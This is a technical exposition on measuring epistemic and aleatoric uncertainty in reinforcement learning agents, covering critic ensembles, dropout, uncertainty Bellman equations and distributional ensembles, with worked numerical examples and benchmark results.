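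Suppose the critics are linear, their initial weights are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent represents each action by a vector of length 1. After the agent has tried one action, the standard deviation of the critics' estimates for any action is √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between that action's vector and the tried action's. This is 1 for an unrelated action (ρ = 0), 0.44 when ρ = 0.9, and 0 for the tried action itself. These values are the same whether the tried action's reward was always 4 or randomly either 0 or 10.

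This kind of disagreement measures how far an action is from the data. An offline agent can use it to avoid actions that the dataset doesn't cover, but not actions covered by only a few noisy records. Suppose a log contains four pulls of the earlier lever that pays 0 or 6 and is worth 3, with payouts of 6, 6, 6 and 0. The average is 4.5. Critics that differ only in their initial weights will all converge to 4.5, so a pessimistic agent subtracts nothing and prefers this lever to the safe one, which is worth 4. If the critics are instead trained on resampled versions of the log, their estimates have a standard deviation of 1.3. Subtracting that gives 3.2, and the agent correctly chooses the safe lever.

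Osband and colleagues suggest that separate targets could also enlarge small initial differences between critics. This can't happen in a table of values with complete data and exact updates. For example, if γ = 0.9 and two critics start with values 10 apart for a state that leads back to itself, each update shrinks the gap by a tenth, leaving less than 0.1 after 44 updates. Any lasting difference must come from how the networks generalise or from fresh uncertainty at each update.

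Many algorithms alternate between updating a distribution over values, given the current targets, and copying that distribution into the targets. *Epistemic Bellman Operators* (van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith, 2025) proves that, for a fixed dataset, this process converges to a single distribution from any starting point if each update applies a contracting rule and adds fresh uncertainty that is independent of the current values. Idealised versions of Bootstrapped DQN meet these conditions. If the added uncertainty is too small, the process still converges, but to a distribution that is too narrow. If it is zero, all the critics end at the same values.

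The infinite-width formula is only an approximation for real networks. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained critics with one hidden layer of 32 to 32,768 units on a small chain environment. The spread collapsed as the networks grew under the weight scaling that the theory assumes, but it kept its expected shape under another scaling that allows very wide networks to learn features from the data. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) similarly reports that, in image classification, the epistemic uncertainty estimated from ensembles nearly disappeared in networks with very many parameters, sometimes even when training data were scarce.

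### Critics that never settle

Critics can also disagree because they keep reacting to the latest samples. Suppose each critic repeatedly draws its own random payout y and moves its estimate a constant fraction a of the way toward it:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × y.

The new payout is independent of the old estimate, so their variances add. If V is the variance of the estimate and σ² the variance of the payouts, then

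new V = (1 − a)²V + a²σ².

Training stops changing the variance when the two sides are equal. This gives V(2a − a²) = a²σ², and therefore

V = aσ²/(2 − a).

For the noisy lever, σ² is 25. With a = 0.1, V is 2.5/1.9 = 1.32, and the standard deviation is 1.15. The critics' variance comes within 1% of V after about 22 updates, and further training doesn't reduce it. Even after a million pulls, the critics disagree as much as if each had averaged 19 separate pulls.

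This disagreement is proportional to the noise and doesn't shrink with data, so penalizing it amounts to penalizing noise. An agent that subtracts one standard deviation scores the noisy lever at 5 − 1.15 = 3.85 and keeps choosing the safe lever. Lowering the step size to 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to 0.35, which is small enough for the agent to prefer the noisy lever. If the step size instead falls as 1/t, where t counts the updates, each estimate is the average of its samples. If every update also uses a new pull, the disagreement is the standard error.

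The independent draws matter as much as the constant step. If two critics receive the same payouts in the same order, each update multiplies the gap between them by 1 − a, and they converge. Bootstrapped DQN on Atari trains its heads on shared batches, which removes most of the disagreement caused by independent draws. Averaging over batches of 32 payouts also reduces it, lowering the standard deviation at a = 0.1 from 1.15 to 0.2. In a neural network trained by plain gradient descent, a is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the prediction's gradient, so it can differ from state to state.

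The table below compares the standard deviation of the critics' predictions for the noisy lever after long training on a log of n pulls. Critics with a constant step each draw their own samples from the log. Where the result depends on which payouts the log contains, the table gives the square root of the average variance.

| Pulls in the log | Standard error | Resampled data | Added noise and a prior | Only initial weights differ | Constant step of 0.1 |
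|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.15 |

A real ensemble can combine several of these effects. Retraining it on a random quarter of the data gives some indication of which one dominates. For actions that the data cover well, disagreement that scales with the standard error should roughly double, while disagreement caused by a constant step size should hardly change.

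### Dropout

Dropout, originally a method for preventing overfitting, switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. If the agent keeps doing this after training, a single network gives a slightly different prediction on each pass. Some researchers treat these predictions as approximate draws from a posterior.

Osband objected in a 2016 workshop paper that with a fixed dropout rate, the spread of these predictions need not shrink as data accumulate. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* states the argument as a lemma. Training minimises the average loss over the dataset, and copying every record a thousand times leaves that average unchanged. The trained weights and the spread of the predictions are therefore the same whether the dataset contains each observation once or a thousand times.

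A network might predict a lever's payout by adding up 100 units, with dropout switching off each unit half the time. With the weights that minimize average loss, its predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.5 for a noisy lever that averages 5, and about 0.4 for a safe lever that averages 4. These figures don't depend on the number of pulls or the noise in the payouts. For the noisy lever, 0.5 happens to be right after 100 pulls, but it is too small before that and too large afterwards. The safe lever gets 0.4 even though its payout never varies.

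Osband and colleagues also reported the opposite problem. In their regression test, dropout gave almost no uncertainty wherever there were data, even though the data were noisy. They add that dropout might still be approximating the posterior it was designed for, since a posterior that assumes the same noise everywhere could show a similar effect.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that the dropout rate must fall toward zero as data accumulate, and have the network learn it. Their loss includes a term that favours a rate near one half, with a weight inversely proportional to the number of records. In a test with a known noise level, the estimated ignorance fell as the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, while the estimated noise approached its true value. The learned rates started near 0.5 and were still between 0.2 and 0.4 in most layers at the end. *Randomized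 Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges the improvement but objects that nothing guarantees how quickly the rate falls.

The size of the spread matters less if the agent only ranks options by uncertainty. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout compressed its uncertainty estimates into a narrow range, which might be good enough for picking the most uncertain option. But an agent that subtracts the uncertainty estimate from a value needs the size of that estimate to be accurate.

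### Shared and independent targets

A pessimistic agent can train each critic on that critic's own targets and subtract the critics' disagreement only when choosing actions. Many algorithms also subtract the disagreement inside the targets, often by taking the minimum over the critics, and train all critics on the same lowered target. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that shared targets can turn the intended penalty into a bonus.

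Suppose an agent's critics have a standard deviation of 0.2 at state A and 2 at state B. Because of how the network generalises, lowering the target for a transition into B by 1 raises the prediction at A by 0.5. With γ = 0.9, subtracting one standard deviation at B lowers the shared target by 1.8, which raises every critic's prediction at A by 0.9. The agent then subtracts the standard deviation of 0.2 at A, so its pessimistic estimate there is 0.7 higher than it would have been without pessimism.

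The general result has the same structure. Let C be the matrix of coefficients c for all the next states in the data, and let S be the matrix 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, which carries effects from one state to another. Let δ be the part of each critic's initial predictions that training leaves in place (the bracket in the earlier formula). With independent targets, the penalty is the standard deviation of Sδ, which cannot be negative. With shared targets, the penalty is S times the standard deviation of δ. This product can be negative because C can have negative entries.

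In the example, independent targets would give a penalty of between 0.7 and 1.1 at A, depending on how the critics' errors at A and B are correlated. The estimate is then always below the ensemble's average, but it can still be above the true value if the average is too high.

To check that this can happen outside the infinite-width theory, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small random datasets with linear critics. They discarded the runs in which the values might diverge, and 221 of the remaining runs contained at least one state-action pair that received a bonus instead of a penalty. The datasets had only 25 transitions each, with states and actions described by 60 random numbers, so the count shows that the problem is easy to produce but doesn't measure how common it is in practice. In another small environment, a chain with a gap in the data, shared targets approximated the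 independent critics' lower bound well.

The benchmark results are stronger evidence. MSG, Ghasemipour and colleagues' offline algorithm, trains each critic as a separate network with its own targets. It trains the policy to maximize the critics' average minus a multiple, usually four or eight, of their standard deviation. In the antmaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. The data show the robot running along other paths, so the agent has to piece together a route. With 64 critics, MSG scored 73 and 71 on the two datasets for the largest maze, while IQL, the best earlier method in the comparison, scored 40 and 48. Versions with shared targets, which differed from MSG by two lines of code, failed completely with both four and 64 critics.

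The difference was smaller on simpler locomotion tasks. With four critics, sharing the minimum worked as well as MSG, while sharing the average minus the standard deviation did worse than using a single critic. With 64 critics, sharing the minimum performed much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG stayed stable.

MSG's critics train on the same batches and differ only in their initial weights, so the theory predicts that their disagreement mainly reflects gaps in coverage. Antmaze calls for caution about these gaps, since the main danger there is choosing actions that the data don't support. These scores therefore don't show that the disagreement would match the standard error of the value estimate for a noisy, well-covered action. On some tasks, MSG also needed an extra term that lowers the values of actions outside the dataset, but one of the two results on the largest maze came without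 it.

### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

In tests by Ghasemipour and colleagues, training 64 separate critics ran at about a ninth of the speed of training one. A single network with 64 outputs that shared all earlier layers ran at 88% of the single critic's speed, but this design and two others meant to reduce computation were unreliable on antmaze and failed with most settings. Bootstrapped DQN's heads share less of the network because each has its own layer of 512 units. Osband and colleagues recognised that sharing reduces diversity.

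*Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* estimates a posterior over the weights of a single network. The network learns a model of the return distribution. The agent then measures how sharply the data determine each weight by averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to returns. The inverse of that average, divided by the number of samples, is the variance of a bell curve centered on the learned weight. The agent draws weights from these bell curves and computes the values they imply. The method needs one extra gradient calculation per update, and it matched Bootstrapped DQN on Deep Sea, a standard test of exploration.

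If the model has the right variance for the noisy lever, the average squared gradient is 1/25, and the recipe gives a standard deviation of 5/√n, which is the standard error. The example agent in the paper instead assumes that returns have a variance of 1 everywhere. For the noisy lever, its average squared gradient is about 25, so the recipe gives a standard deviation of only about 0.2/√n. A lever with twice the noise would get half that standard deviation, as if the agent knew its value better. A scaling factor can correct the overall size of the estimates but not this reversed ordering. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a variance of 1 gives a crude model of returns, and they leave better models to future work.

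An epinet is a small network attached to a larger one, whose internal features it takes as input along with a random vector. The agent adds the epinet's output to the larger network's prediction. Each vector gives a different prediction, so the agent can sample any number of variants without storing separate critics. An ensemble is the special case in which the random input selects one of several networks. If every vector trains on the same payouts, nothing in the training makes the spread of predictions match the standard error, but the agent can fix this by giving each vector its own perturbed version of the data.

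Universal value-function uncertainties, a method from 2025, replaces the ensemble with a problem whose answer the agent already knows. A network with fixed random weights defines an arbitrary function g. The agent trains a second network on artificial rewards g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′), for which g is the exact value function. Where the second network still differs from g, the data were insufficient to recover g. The test doesn't use real rewards, so it measures data coverage. On the noisy lever, the difference would disappear once the network had fitted a single pull, even though the standard error of the lever's value would still be 5.

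## Carrying ignorance back through time

An agent can know exactly where an action leads and still be ignorant of its value, because the value depends on everything that comes later. Suppose a corridor leads to a room that contains only the noisy lever. The agent has walked the corridor a million times but pulled the lever only four times. If it measures ignorance by counting visits, it will treat the corridor as fully known. But the corridor's value is γ times the lever's value, and the agent's estimate of the lever's value has a standard error of 2.5.

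With γ = 0.9, the standard error for the corridor is 2.25. Multiplying an uncertain quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ², so the variance falls from 6.25 to 5.06. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) derives the same rule for a sequence of independent errors, where an error t steps ahead contributes γ²ᵗ times its variance. Variance is therefore discounted more steeply than reward. For γ = 0.99, the weights on all future rewards add up to 100, while those on future variances add up to about 50.

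An uncertainty Bellman equation uses this rule to pass ignorance backward. In its usual discounted form, the variance U of the agent's beliefs about the value of a state s is

U(s) = γ²u(s) + γ² × (average of U(s′)),

where u(s) is a local term for the step out of s, and the average is over the next states s′ that the agent expects. The equation has the same form as the ordinary Bellman equation, with u in place of the reward and γ² as the discount. An agent can therefore learn U by temporal-difference updates, just as it learns values. Versions of the equation differ mainly in the local term.

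### Adding variances along a route

*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) proposed the equation as an alternative to adding a separate bonus at every step. In the paper's example, an agent knows where two actions lead but not their average rewards. One action gives a single reward with variance σ². The other starts a chain of H steps, each with an independent reward of variance σ²/H. After the agent tries each action n times, its estimate of either action's value has variance σ²/n. The uncertainty Bellman equation gives this result for both actions because it adds variances. An agent that adds standard errors at every step instead gets σ√(H/n) for the chain, which is √H times the correct standard error of σ/√n.

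The paper simulated this with ten steps, a single reward averaging 1 and a chain averaging 0. The agent that used the equation quickly settled on the single reward, while the agent that added bonuses kept returning to the chain for much longer.

The same mistake makes a pessimistic agent penalize long routes too much. Suppose the total reward of a ten-step route has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, like the noisy lever. After 100 runs, the standard error of the route's value is 0.5. Subtracting that gives 4.5, so the agent prefers the route to the safe lever, which is worth 4. If the agent instead adds up the standard errors of the ten steps, which are 0.158 each, it subtracts 1.58, scores the route at 3.42, and wrongly chooses the safe lever.

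### Two upper bounds

The local term of O'Donoghue and colleagues has two parts. One is the variance of the agent's beliefs about the average reward. The other concerns transitions:

Q²ₘₐₓ × Σ (variance of the probability of reaching s′) / (average of that probability),

where Qₘₐₓ is the largest size that any value could have and the sum runs over next states. They prove that the resulting U is never smaller than the posterior variance of the value, provided that average rewards are bounded and the agent can't return to a state within an episode.

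The bound can be very loose because the transition part ignores what the next states are worth. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B, and the agent thinks the chance of A is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Each room's probability then has a variance of 0.01 and an average of 0.5, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.02. If Qₘₐₓ is 10, the transition part is 100 × (0.02 + 0.02) = 4. It is 4 even if both rooms are worth the same and it makes no difference where the action leads.

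Zhou, Li and Wang (2019), in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*, use the estimated values of the next states instead. Their local term, for known rewards, is

w(s) = variance over plausible environments p of the average of V̄(s′) under p,

where V̄(s′) is the agent's mean estimate of the value of s′. In the example, w is 0 if both rooms are worth 4, and 1 if they are worth 10 and 0. Zhou and colleagues prove that their U is still an upper bound and is tighter than the earlier one, under the assumption that the unknowns at different states are independent. For the comparison they also assume that rewards are independent of transitions.

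The agent trains an ensemble of networks that each predict the next state and reward. Each prediction implies a value for the current action, and the variance of these values is the local uncertainty term. The agent adds these terms backward along a simulated trajectory and takes the square root. It uses the result as a bonus when exploring and as a penalty on changes to action probabilities when updating its policy, so the policy changes less where values are uncertain.

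### The exact local term

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found that the excess left in this bound comes from noise. For known rewards, their local term is

u(s) = Var over s′ ~ p̄ of [V̄(s′)] − average over p of (Var over s′ ~ p of [Vₚ(s′)]).

The first part is the total variance of next-state values under the agent's average model p̄, which mixes noise with ignorance about transitions. The second part is the noise averaged over plausible environments. For each environment p, it measures how much the next state's value varies by chance, using that environment's values Vₚ. If the policy is random, both parts include the variation due to its choice of action.

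With this term, U exactly equals the posterior variance if the agent's beliefs about transitions from different states are independent and the agent never visits a state twice in an episode. If rewards are also unknown, the equation needs further independence assumptions and an extra term for the variance of the rewards.

The local term can be negative because averaging over several next states cancels some of the errors in their values. Suppose a fair coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with its own noisy lever. The agent has pulled each lever 25 times, so each value has a standard error of 1. Ignoring discounting, the value before the toss is the average of the two, and its variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. But the equation passes back the average of the two variances, which is 1, so the local term must be −0.5. The formula gives this result if the two estimates are equal, because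 the total variance is then zero and the average noise is 0.5.

### A worked example

Luis and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small process with two uncertain probabilities. The first, δ, is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.6, and the second, β, is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.4. Their numbers follow if the process moves from the first state to a second with probability δ, and from there to a reward of 100 with probability β, with no reward on any other path and no discounting.

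The second state is worth 100β, which is either 50 or 40, so its variance is 25. The first state is worth 100δβ, which is 35, 30, 28 or 24 with equal probability. The equation should produce the variance of these four numbers, which is 15.7.

The exact local term is the total variance of the next state's mean value minus the average noise over the four possible environments. The mean value is 45 with probability 0.65 and 0 otherwise, so the total variance is 45² × 0.65 × 0.35 = 460.7. The average noise is 461.25, which makes the exact local term −0.6. The bound's local term is the variance of 45δ, which the paper lists as 5.0. Both versions then add the variance of the second state, multiplied by the average probability of reaching it.

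| At the first state | Exact equation | Bound of Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Local term | −0.6 | 5.0 |
| Passed back from the second state (0.65 × 25) | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Resulting variance | 15.7 | 21.3 |

The bound is 36% too high. An error of 1 in the value of the second state changes the value of the first by δ, so the variance passed back should be multiplied by δ², which averages 0.425. The equation instead multiplies it by the average of δ, 0.65. The difference of 0.225 is the average of δ(1 − δ), which is the noise in the first transition. Multiplied by 25, it gives 5.6, the gap between the bound and the exact variance. If δ could only be 0 or 1, δ² would equal δ and the gap would be zero.

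Luis and colleagues prove this in general. The gap in the local term is the average chance variation in Vₚ(s′) − V̄(s′), the error in the estimated value of the next state. The gap is zero if the agent knows the values of the next states, or if the environment and the policy are deterministic, because only one next state and action are possible in that case.

### The extra penalty in random environments

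A pessimistic agent that uses the bound therefore subtracts too much wherever the next state is random. Suppose a random route leads to one of 100 rooms with equal probability, and each room has its own noisy lever. The agent has pulled every lever 16 times and estimates each lever's value at 5, with a standard error of 1.25. The errors mostly cancel in the average, so the route's value has a standard error of only 0.125. The bound still gives 1.25, because the agent knows the transition probabilities and the local term w is zero.

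Subtracting the exact figure gives 4.875, so the agent takes the random route. Subtracting the bound gives 3.75, so it chooses the safe lever, worth 4. Both methods would correctly subtract 1.25 for a deterministic path to just one of these levers.

Unlike a penalty on the spread of returns, this extra penalty shrinks as data accumulates. Once the agent has pulled every lever more than 25 times, the bound falls below 1 and the agent takes the random route. The bound therefore only delays the better choice for an agent that can collect more data, but an offline agent whose log contains 16 pulls of each lever will never choose that route.

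Using the exact term in practice brings back part of the problem. Negative local terms can produce negative variances when the assumptions fail, so Luis and colleagues usually replace those terms with zero. In their small process, this raises the variance only from 15.7 to 16.3, still much better than 21.3. In the example with 100 rooms, however, the exact local term is about −1.55. Replacing it with zero restores the bound completely, and the agent goes back to the safe lever.

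### Exploration experiments

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested their equation on 57 Atari games. They kept the DQN agent's method of learning values but replaced its random exploration with draws from a normal distribution around each value estimate, using the learned U as the variance. After 200 million frames, the median score was 126% of a human expert's when each update carried uncertainty back over 150 steps, and 95% when it covered one step. Plain DQN reached 79%, and DQN with the square root of the local uncertainty added to its rewards reached 77%. This suggests that passing variances backward helped more than the local estimate alone.

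The local uncertainty estimate used for Atari is roughly a constant divided by the number of visits to similar states. It would assign the safe and noisy levers the same uncertainty after the same number of pulls. The Atari results therefore support propagating uncertainty, but they do not test whether the agent learned more slowly about noisy actions, as it should.

An accurate variance may not be enough, depending on how the agent uses it. *Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018) considers an agent that must choose "up" L times in a row to reach a reward. If the agent draws a value for each state and action independently, from symmetric distributions with the same centre for both actions, it succeeds with probability at most 2⁻ᴸ per episode, however accurate the variances are. For L = 10, that is less than one in a thousand. The paper's method draws one set of reward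 weights and computes all the values from it, so the values are consistent with each other. It beat the agent of O'Donoghue and colleagues on 43 of 49 Atari games.

This objection applies to methods that use random draws. Janz and colleagues themselves call propagation desirable for upper confidence bounds, which add a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. A lower confidence bound subtracts such a multiple, so a pessimistic agent also needs an accurate variance.

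Luis and colleagues compared the exact equation with the tighter bound, using each as an exploration bonus. One test was DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at a time and must go right at every step to find a reward of 1, with a small penalty for each move. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent lost the least reward with the exact equation at every grid size. The exact equation probably helped because the agent's prior includes random environments, so the gap between the equation and the bound is positive until the data rule those environments out. If the agent knew in advance that DeepSea is deterministic, the gap should vanish.

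The exact version also did best in a grid of seven rooms where 5% of moves went to a random neighbouring cell. In a continuous task, swinging up a pendulum whose angle was subject to random noise, the exact version beat the bound at all three noise levels, as the theory would predict. But an agent that averaged its critics and had no uncertainty bonus also did well, and the authors say they cannot make broad claims from the continuous tasks.

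### Where the assumptions fail

Including the time step in the state formally satisfies the rule against repeated states, because the same room at step 3 and at step 4 then counts as two states. But the agent's errors about the two states are not independent if both contain the same lever, with the same unknown average.

Suppose an episode consists of ten pulls of the noisy lever, and the agent knows its average payout with a standard error of 0.5. The value of the episode is ten times that average, so its standard error is 5. An equation that treats the ten steps as independent adds ten variances of 0.25 and gives a standard error of 1.58. The supposed upper bound is therefore far too low, and a pessimistic agent using it would be overconfident.

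Neural networks create similar dependence between states because they generalise from one to another. In *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) note that a network's errors can't generally be assumed independent. They add variances inside the search tree of the game-playing algorithms AlphaZero and MuZero, but also suggest adding standard deviations instead, which gives an upper bound on the total's standard deviation whatever the correlations. For the ten pulls, this sum is 5, which is exactly right. For the earlier ten-step route with independent errors, it was √10 times too large. An agent that doesn't know how its errors are correlated can't tell which calculation is more accurate.

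*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) studies networks with fixed random functions added, similar to those of Osband and colleagues. When such a network trains on its own temporal-difference targets, the random function enters the targets as if it were part of the reward, and the errors spread backward. The paper proposes separate losses for learning values from rewards and for propagating uncertainty.

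O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that in their Atari experiments, states can repeat, the policy keeps changing, and the agent only approximates the local uncertainty and the solution to the equation. They describe the resulting method as a heuristic.

### Offline results with a substitute local term

When Luis and colleagues later extended their work, they found the local term hard to use with neural networks. The term depends on how much the average value varies across the next states the learned models predict. If the models predict similar next states, it can be tiny even when the critics' value estimates for those states differ widely. In many environments it averaged about 0.001, too small for a network to learn from easily.

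They replaced it with the variance of the critics' predictions for the current state and action. Each critic trains on simulated data from a different learned model, and the ensemble of models serves as an approximate posterior. Another network then propagates this variance backward, multiplying it by the squared discount γ² at each step. The result is deliberately an upper bound, because the critics' disagreement at a state already includes ignorance about later states, and propagation counts that ignorance again at every step. If the critics' variance is v at every step of a long trajectory, the propagated variance is γ²v/(1 − γ²). For γ = 0.99 this is about 49v, so the standard deviation is about seven times that of the original disagreement.

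The larger signal helped exploration. The agent beat the alternatives on four of six control tasks, all with rare rewards and a cost for each movement.

For offline learning, they changed the sign, subtracting one standard deviation from the average value. They tested this on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, covering three simulated robots and four kinds of data. Each agent used five learned models and trained for a million steps. The table gives average scores on a scale where 100 represents an expert. In the last column, each model has two critics and the agent uses the lower of their predictions, which is another form of pessimism.

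| Penalty subtracted | One critic per model | Lower of two critics per model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| Critics' disagreement | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| Disagreement passed backward | 70.4 | 70.2 |

With one critic per model, the propagated penalty clearly worked best. The difference was largest on the one-legged Hopper robot. On its medium-quality dataset, the agent scored 105 with the propagated penalty, 75 with the plain disagreement penalty, and 41 with no penalty. But taking the lower of two critics' estimates did as well without any explicit penalty, and adding the propagated penalty to it didn't improve the average result. Luis and colleagues suggest that the combination was too cautious and needed a smaller multiplier.

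In the first column's comparison, every agent subtracted one standard deviation, but the propagated standard deviations were larger, so part of the gain may have come from a bigger penalty. Comparing the methods with the best multiplier for each would separate the effect of propagation from the effect of penalty size. The tasks also use deterministic simulated physics, so they don't test whether the penalty would be too large for an action with random consequences.

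## Estimating both at once with ensembles of return distributions

An ensemble of ordinary critics measures disagreement about values but doesn't estimate noise, while a single distributional critic estimates noise but mixes its own errors into the estimate. Several groups therefore train an ensemble in which every network predicts a whole return distribution. For each action, this gives a table with one row per network and one column per quantile. Variation along a row reflects the spread of returns, and down a column it reflects disagreement between networks. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be estimated from the table in more than one way, and the choice affects how quickly a penalty for epistemic uncertainty fades.

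### Splitting the total variance

Let yᵢ(θ) be quantile i as predicted by network θ, let mᵢ be the average of that quantile over the networks, and let m be the average of the whole table. Clements and colleagues define the two uncertainties as

ignorance = average over i of [variance over θ of yᵢ(θ)]

noise = variance over i of mᵢ

The two add up to the variance of all the numbers in the table. To see this, split each number's distance from the overall average into two steps:

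yᵢ(θ) − m = [yᵢ(θ) − mᵢ] + [mᵢ − m]

We square both sides and average over the table. The square of the first bracket averages to the ignorance term, and the square of the second averages to the noise term. The cross term, twice the product of the brackets, averages to zero because within each column the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero.

In principle θ ranges over the agent's whole posterior, which would take a great many networks. Clements and colleagues show how to estimate both terms from just two, A and B:

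ignorance ≈ ½ × average over i of [yᵢ(A) − yᵢ(B)]²

noise ≈ covariance over i of yᵢ(A) and yᵢ(B)

The factor of one half is needed because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. The covariance multiplies each quantile's distance from the mean in network A by the corresponding distance in network B, then averages the products. If the networks' errors are independent, they cancel on average. A single network's variance squares each error, so the errors always add to the total. For the earlier action that always returns 4, where a single network's variance averaged 3, the covariance averages 0. An individual covariance estimate can still be negative, and replacing negative estimates with zero brings back part of the bias.

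### Two networks that agree on the value

Suppose network A predicts the quantiles (1, 5, 9) for an action and network B predicts (3, 5, 7). The differences between matching quantiles are −2, 0 and 2. The ignorance estimate is half their mean square, ½ × (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 1.33. The quantiles deviate from their own network's mean by (−4, 0, 4) for A and (−2, 0, 2) for B. The noise estimate is the mean product of matching deviations, (8 + 0 + 8)/3 = 5.33. The two estimates add up to 6.67, the variance of all six numbers.

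Both networks estimate the action's value as 5. Their predictions differ only in how widely its returns vary, but the formula counts this difference as epistemic uncertainty. An agent that subtracts the corresponding standard deviation, 1.15, scores the action at 3.85 and chooses the safe lever, which has a value of 4, even though the networks' estimates of the action's value do not differ.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a different split that avoids this, for ensembles whose members each predict a mean and a variance. Ignorance is the variance of the members' means, and noise is the mean of their variances. Here the means are equal, so ignorance is 0 and noise is 6.67. This ignorance term measures disagreement about the value, but the noise term now includes the members' disagreement about the spread. Clements and colleagues set out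 to remove this bias.

The total variance has three parts: disagreement about the value, disagreement about the shape of the distribution, and noise. A method with only two terms has to include disagreement about the shape in one of them. This disagreement is a form of ignorance, since more data would reduce it. It is irrelevant to a risk-neutral agent, though it may matter to a risk-averse one.

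| Method | Ignorance | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Two-network estimates | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| Same split, dividing by the number of networks | 0.67 | 6.00 |
| Variance of the means, and mean of the variances | 0 | 6.67 |

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) uses the formula in the middle row. That formula underestimates the ignorance term on average, by half with two networks and by a tenth with ten. The paper also describes the total as the variance of Q across networks, which can't be right, because that variance is zero in this example.

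### A penalty that fades too slowly

Disagreement about shape greatly affects the ignorance estimate for the noisy lever. Suppose each network has many quantiles and fits its own resampled log of 100 pulls, and one log contains 47 payouts of 10 while another contains 53. The first network puts its top 47% of quantiles at 10, and the second puts its top 53% there. Their quantiles match at 94% of the positions and differ by 10 at the other 6%, so the ignorance estimate is ½ × 0.06 × 10² = 3, a standard deviation of 1.7. The two networks' values, 4.7 and 5.3, differ by only 0.6. Using that difference instead gives ½ × 0.6² = 0.18, a standard deviation of 0.42, which is close to the true standard error of 0.5.

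The formula squares the differences before averaging them, so a few large differences account for most of the average. The share of quantiles on which two networks differ falls as 1/√n. The estimated variance therefore also falls as 1/√n, averaging about 28/√n, when it should fall as 1/n.

| Pulls | Standard error | Standard deviation from the ignorance term | Noisy lever's score after subtracting it |
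|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 800 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 4.5 |

An agent that subtracts the standard error switches to the noisy lever after about 25 pulls, but one that subtracts this quantity switches only after about 800. The second penalty also shrinks with more pulls, unlike a penalty on the spread of returns, but an offline agent with a log of only a few hundred pulls would still choose the worse lever.

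The problem is mild when returns follow a bell curve. The variance of the estimated standard deviation is then about half that of the estimated mean, so the ignorance term is 1.5 times the squared standard error however large n is, which makes the penalty about 22% too big. The problem is severe when returns fall into separate groups, such as wins and losses.

Using only two networks creates a related difficulty. Clements and colleagues prove that their estimates become precise as the number of quantiles grows, if the errors of different quantiles are uncorrelated. But uncorrelated errors also cancel in the value, which is the average of the quantiles. With 50 quantiles, the ignorance term would be 50 times the variance of the value, and a penalty based on its square root would be about seven times too large. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the term measures the variance of the value,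 but two networks then give only one independent comparison. If those errors are also normally distributed, the estimated variance would be less than a tenth of the true variance about a quarter of the time.

Real networks lie between these extremes. In a small regression test, Clements and colleagues found strongly correlated outputs and poor uncertainty estimates with 10 units per layer. With 100 units per layer, one network's outputs gave estimates close to those of an ensemble of 20 networks. The researchers also note that if two networks both overestimate every quantile, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty will be too low. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* addresses such shared errors by adding the distance between the ensemble's prediction and the training target to the epistemic estimate it uses to choose which experiences to replay.

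### UA-DQN and the windy ledge

Clements and colleagues built the two estimates into an agent called UA-DQN, for "uncertainty-aware". One network learns the return distribution by quantile regression, as in QR-DQN. Two auxiliary networks train on the same targets, with a method that makes them approximate draws from a posterior. For each action, the agent

1. takes the average of the main network's quantiles,
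2. subtracts λ times the estimated standard deviation of the noise,
3. draws a random score from a bell curve centred on the result, with a variance proportional to the estimated ignorance.

It then takes the action with the highest score. The constant λ sets the degree of risk aversion, and the random draw provides exploration.

The first test is a grid of two rows and five columns beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the goal. On the ledge, wind has a 5% chance of knocking the agent off, which ends the episode. The risky path along the ledge returns 4.8 on average, while the safe path always returns 4. Over 30 training runs, QR-DQN fell most often, because it took the risky path and also explored at random. UA-DQN with λ = 0 fell less often but still used the ledge. With λ = 0.5, it learned to take the safe path.

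The risk-averse agent gives up 0.8 points per episode to avoid noise, and more experience will not change this. If a fall loses about 8 points and happens on one run in ten, the standard deviation is 2.4. The agent subtracts half of that, 1.2, and scores the risky path at 3.6. Clements and colleagues wanted this behaviour and judged the agents by their falls. The risk-neutral agent would have the better policy if they were judged by average return.

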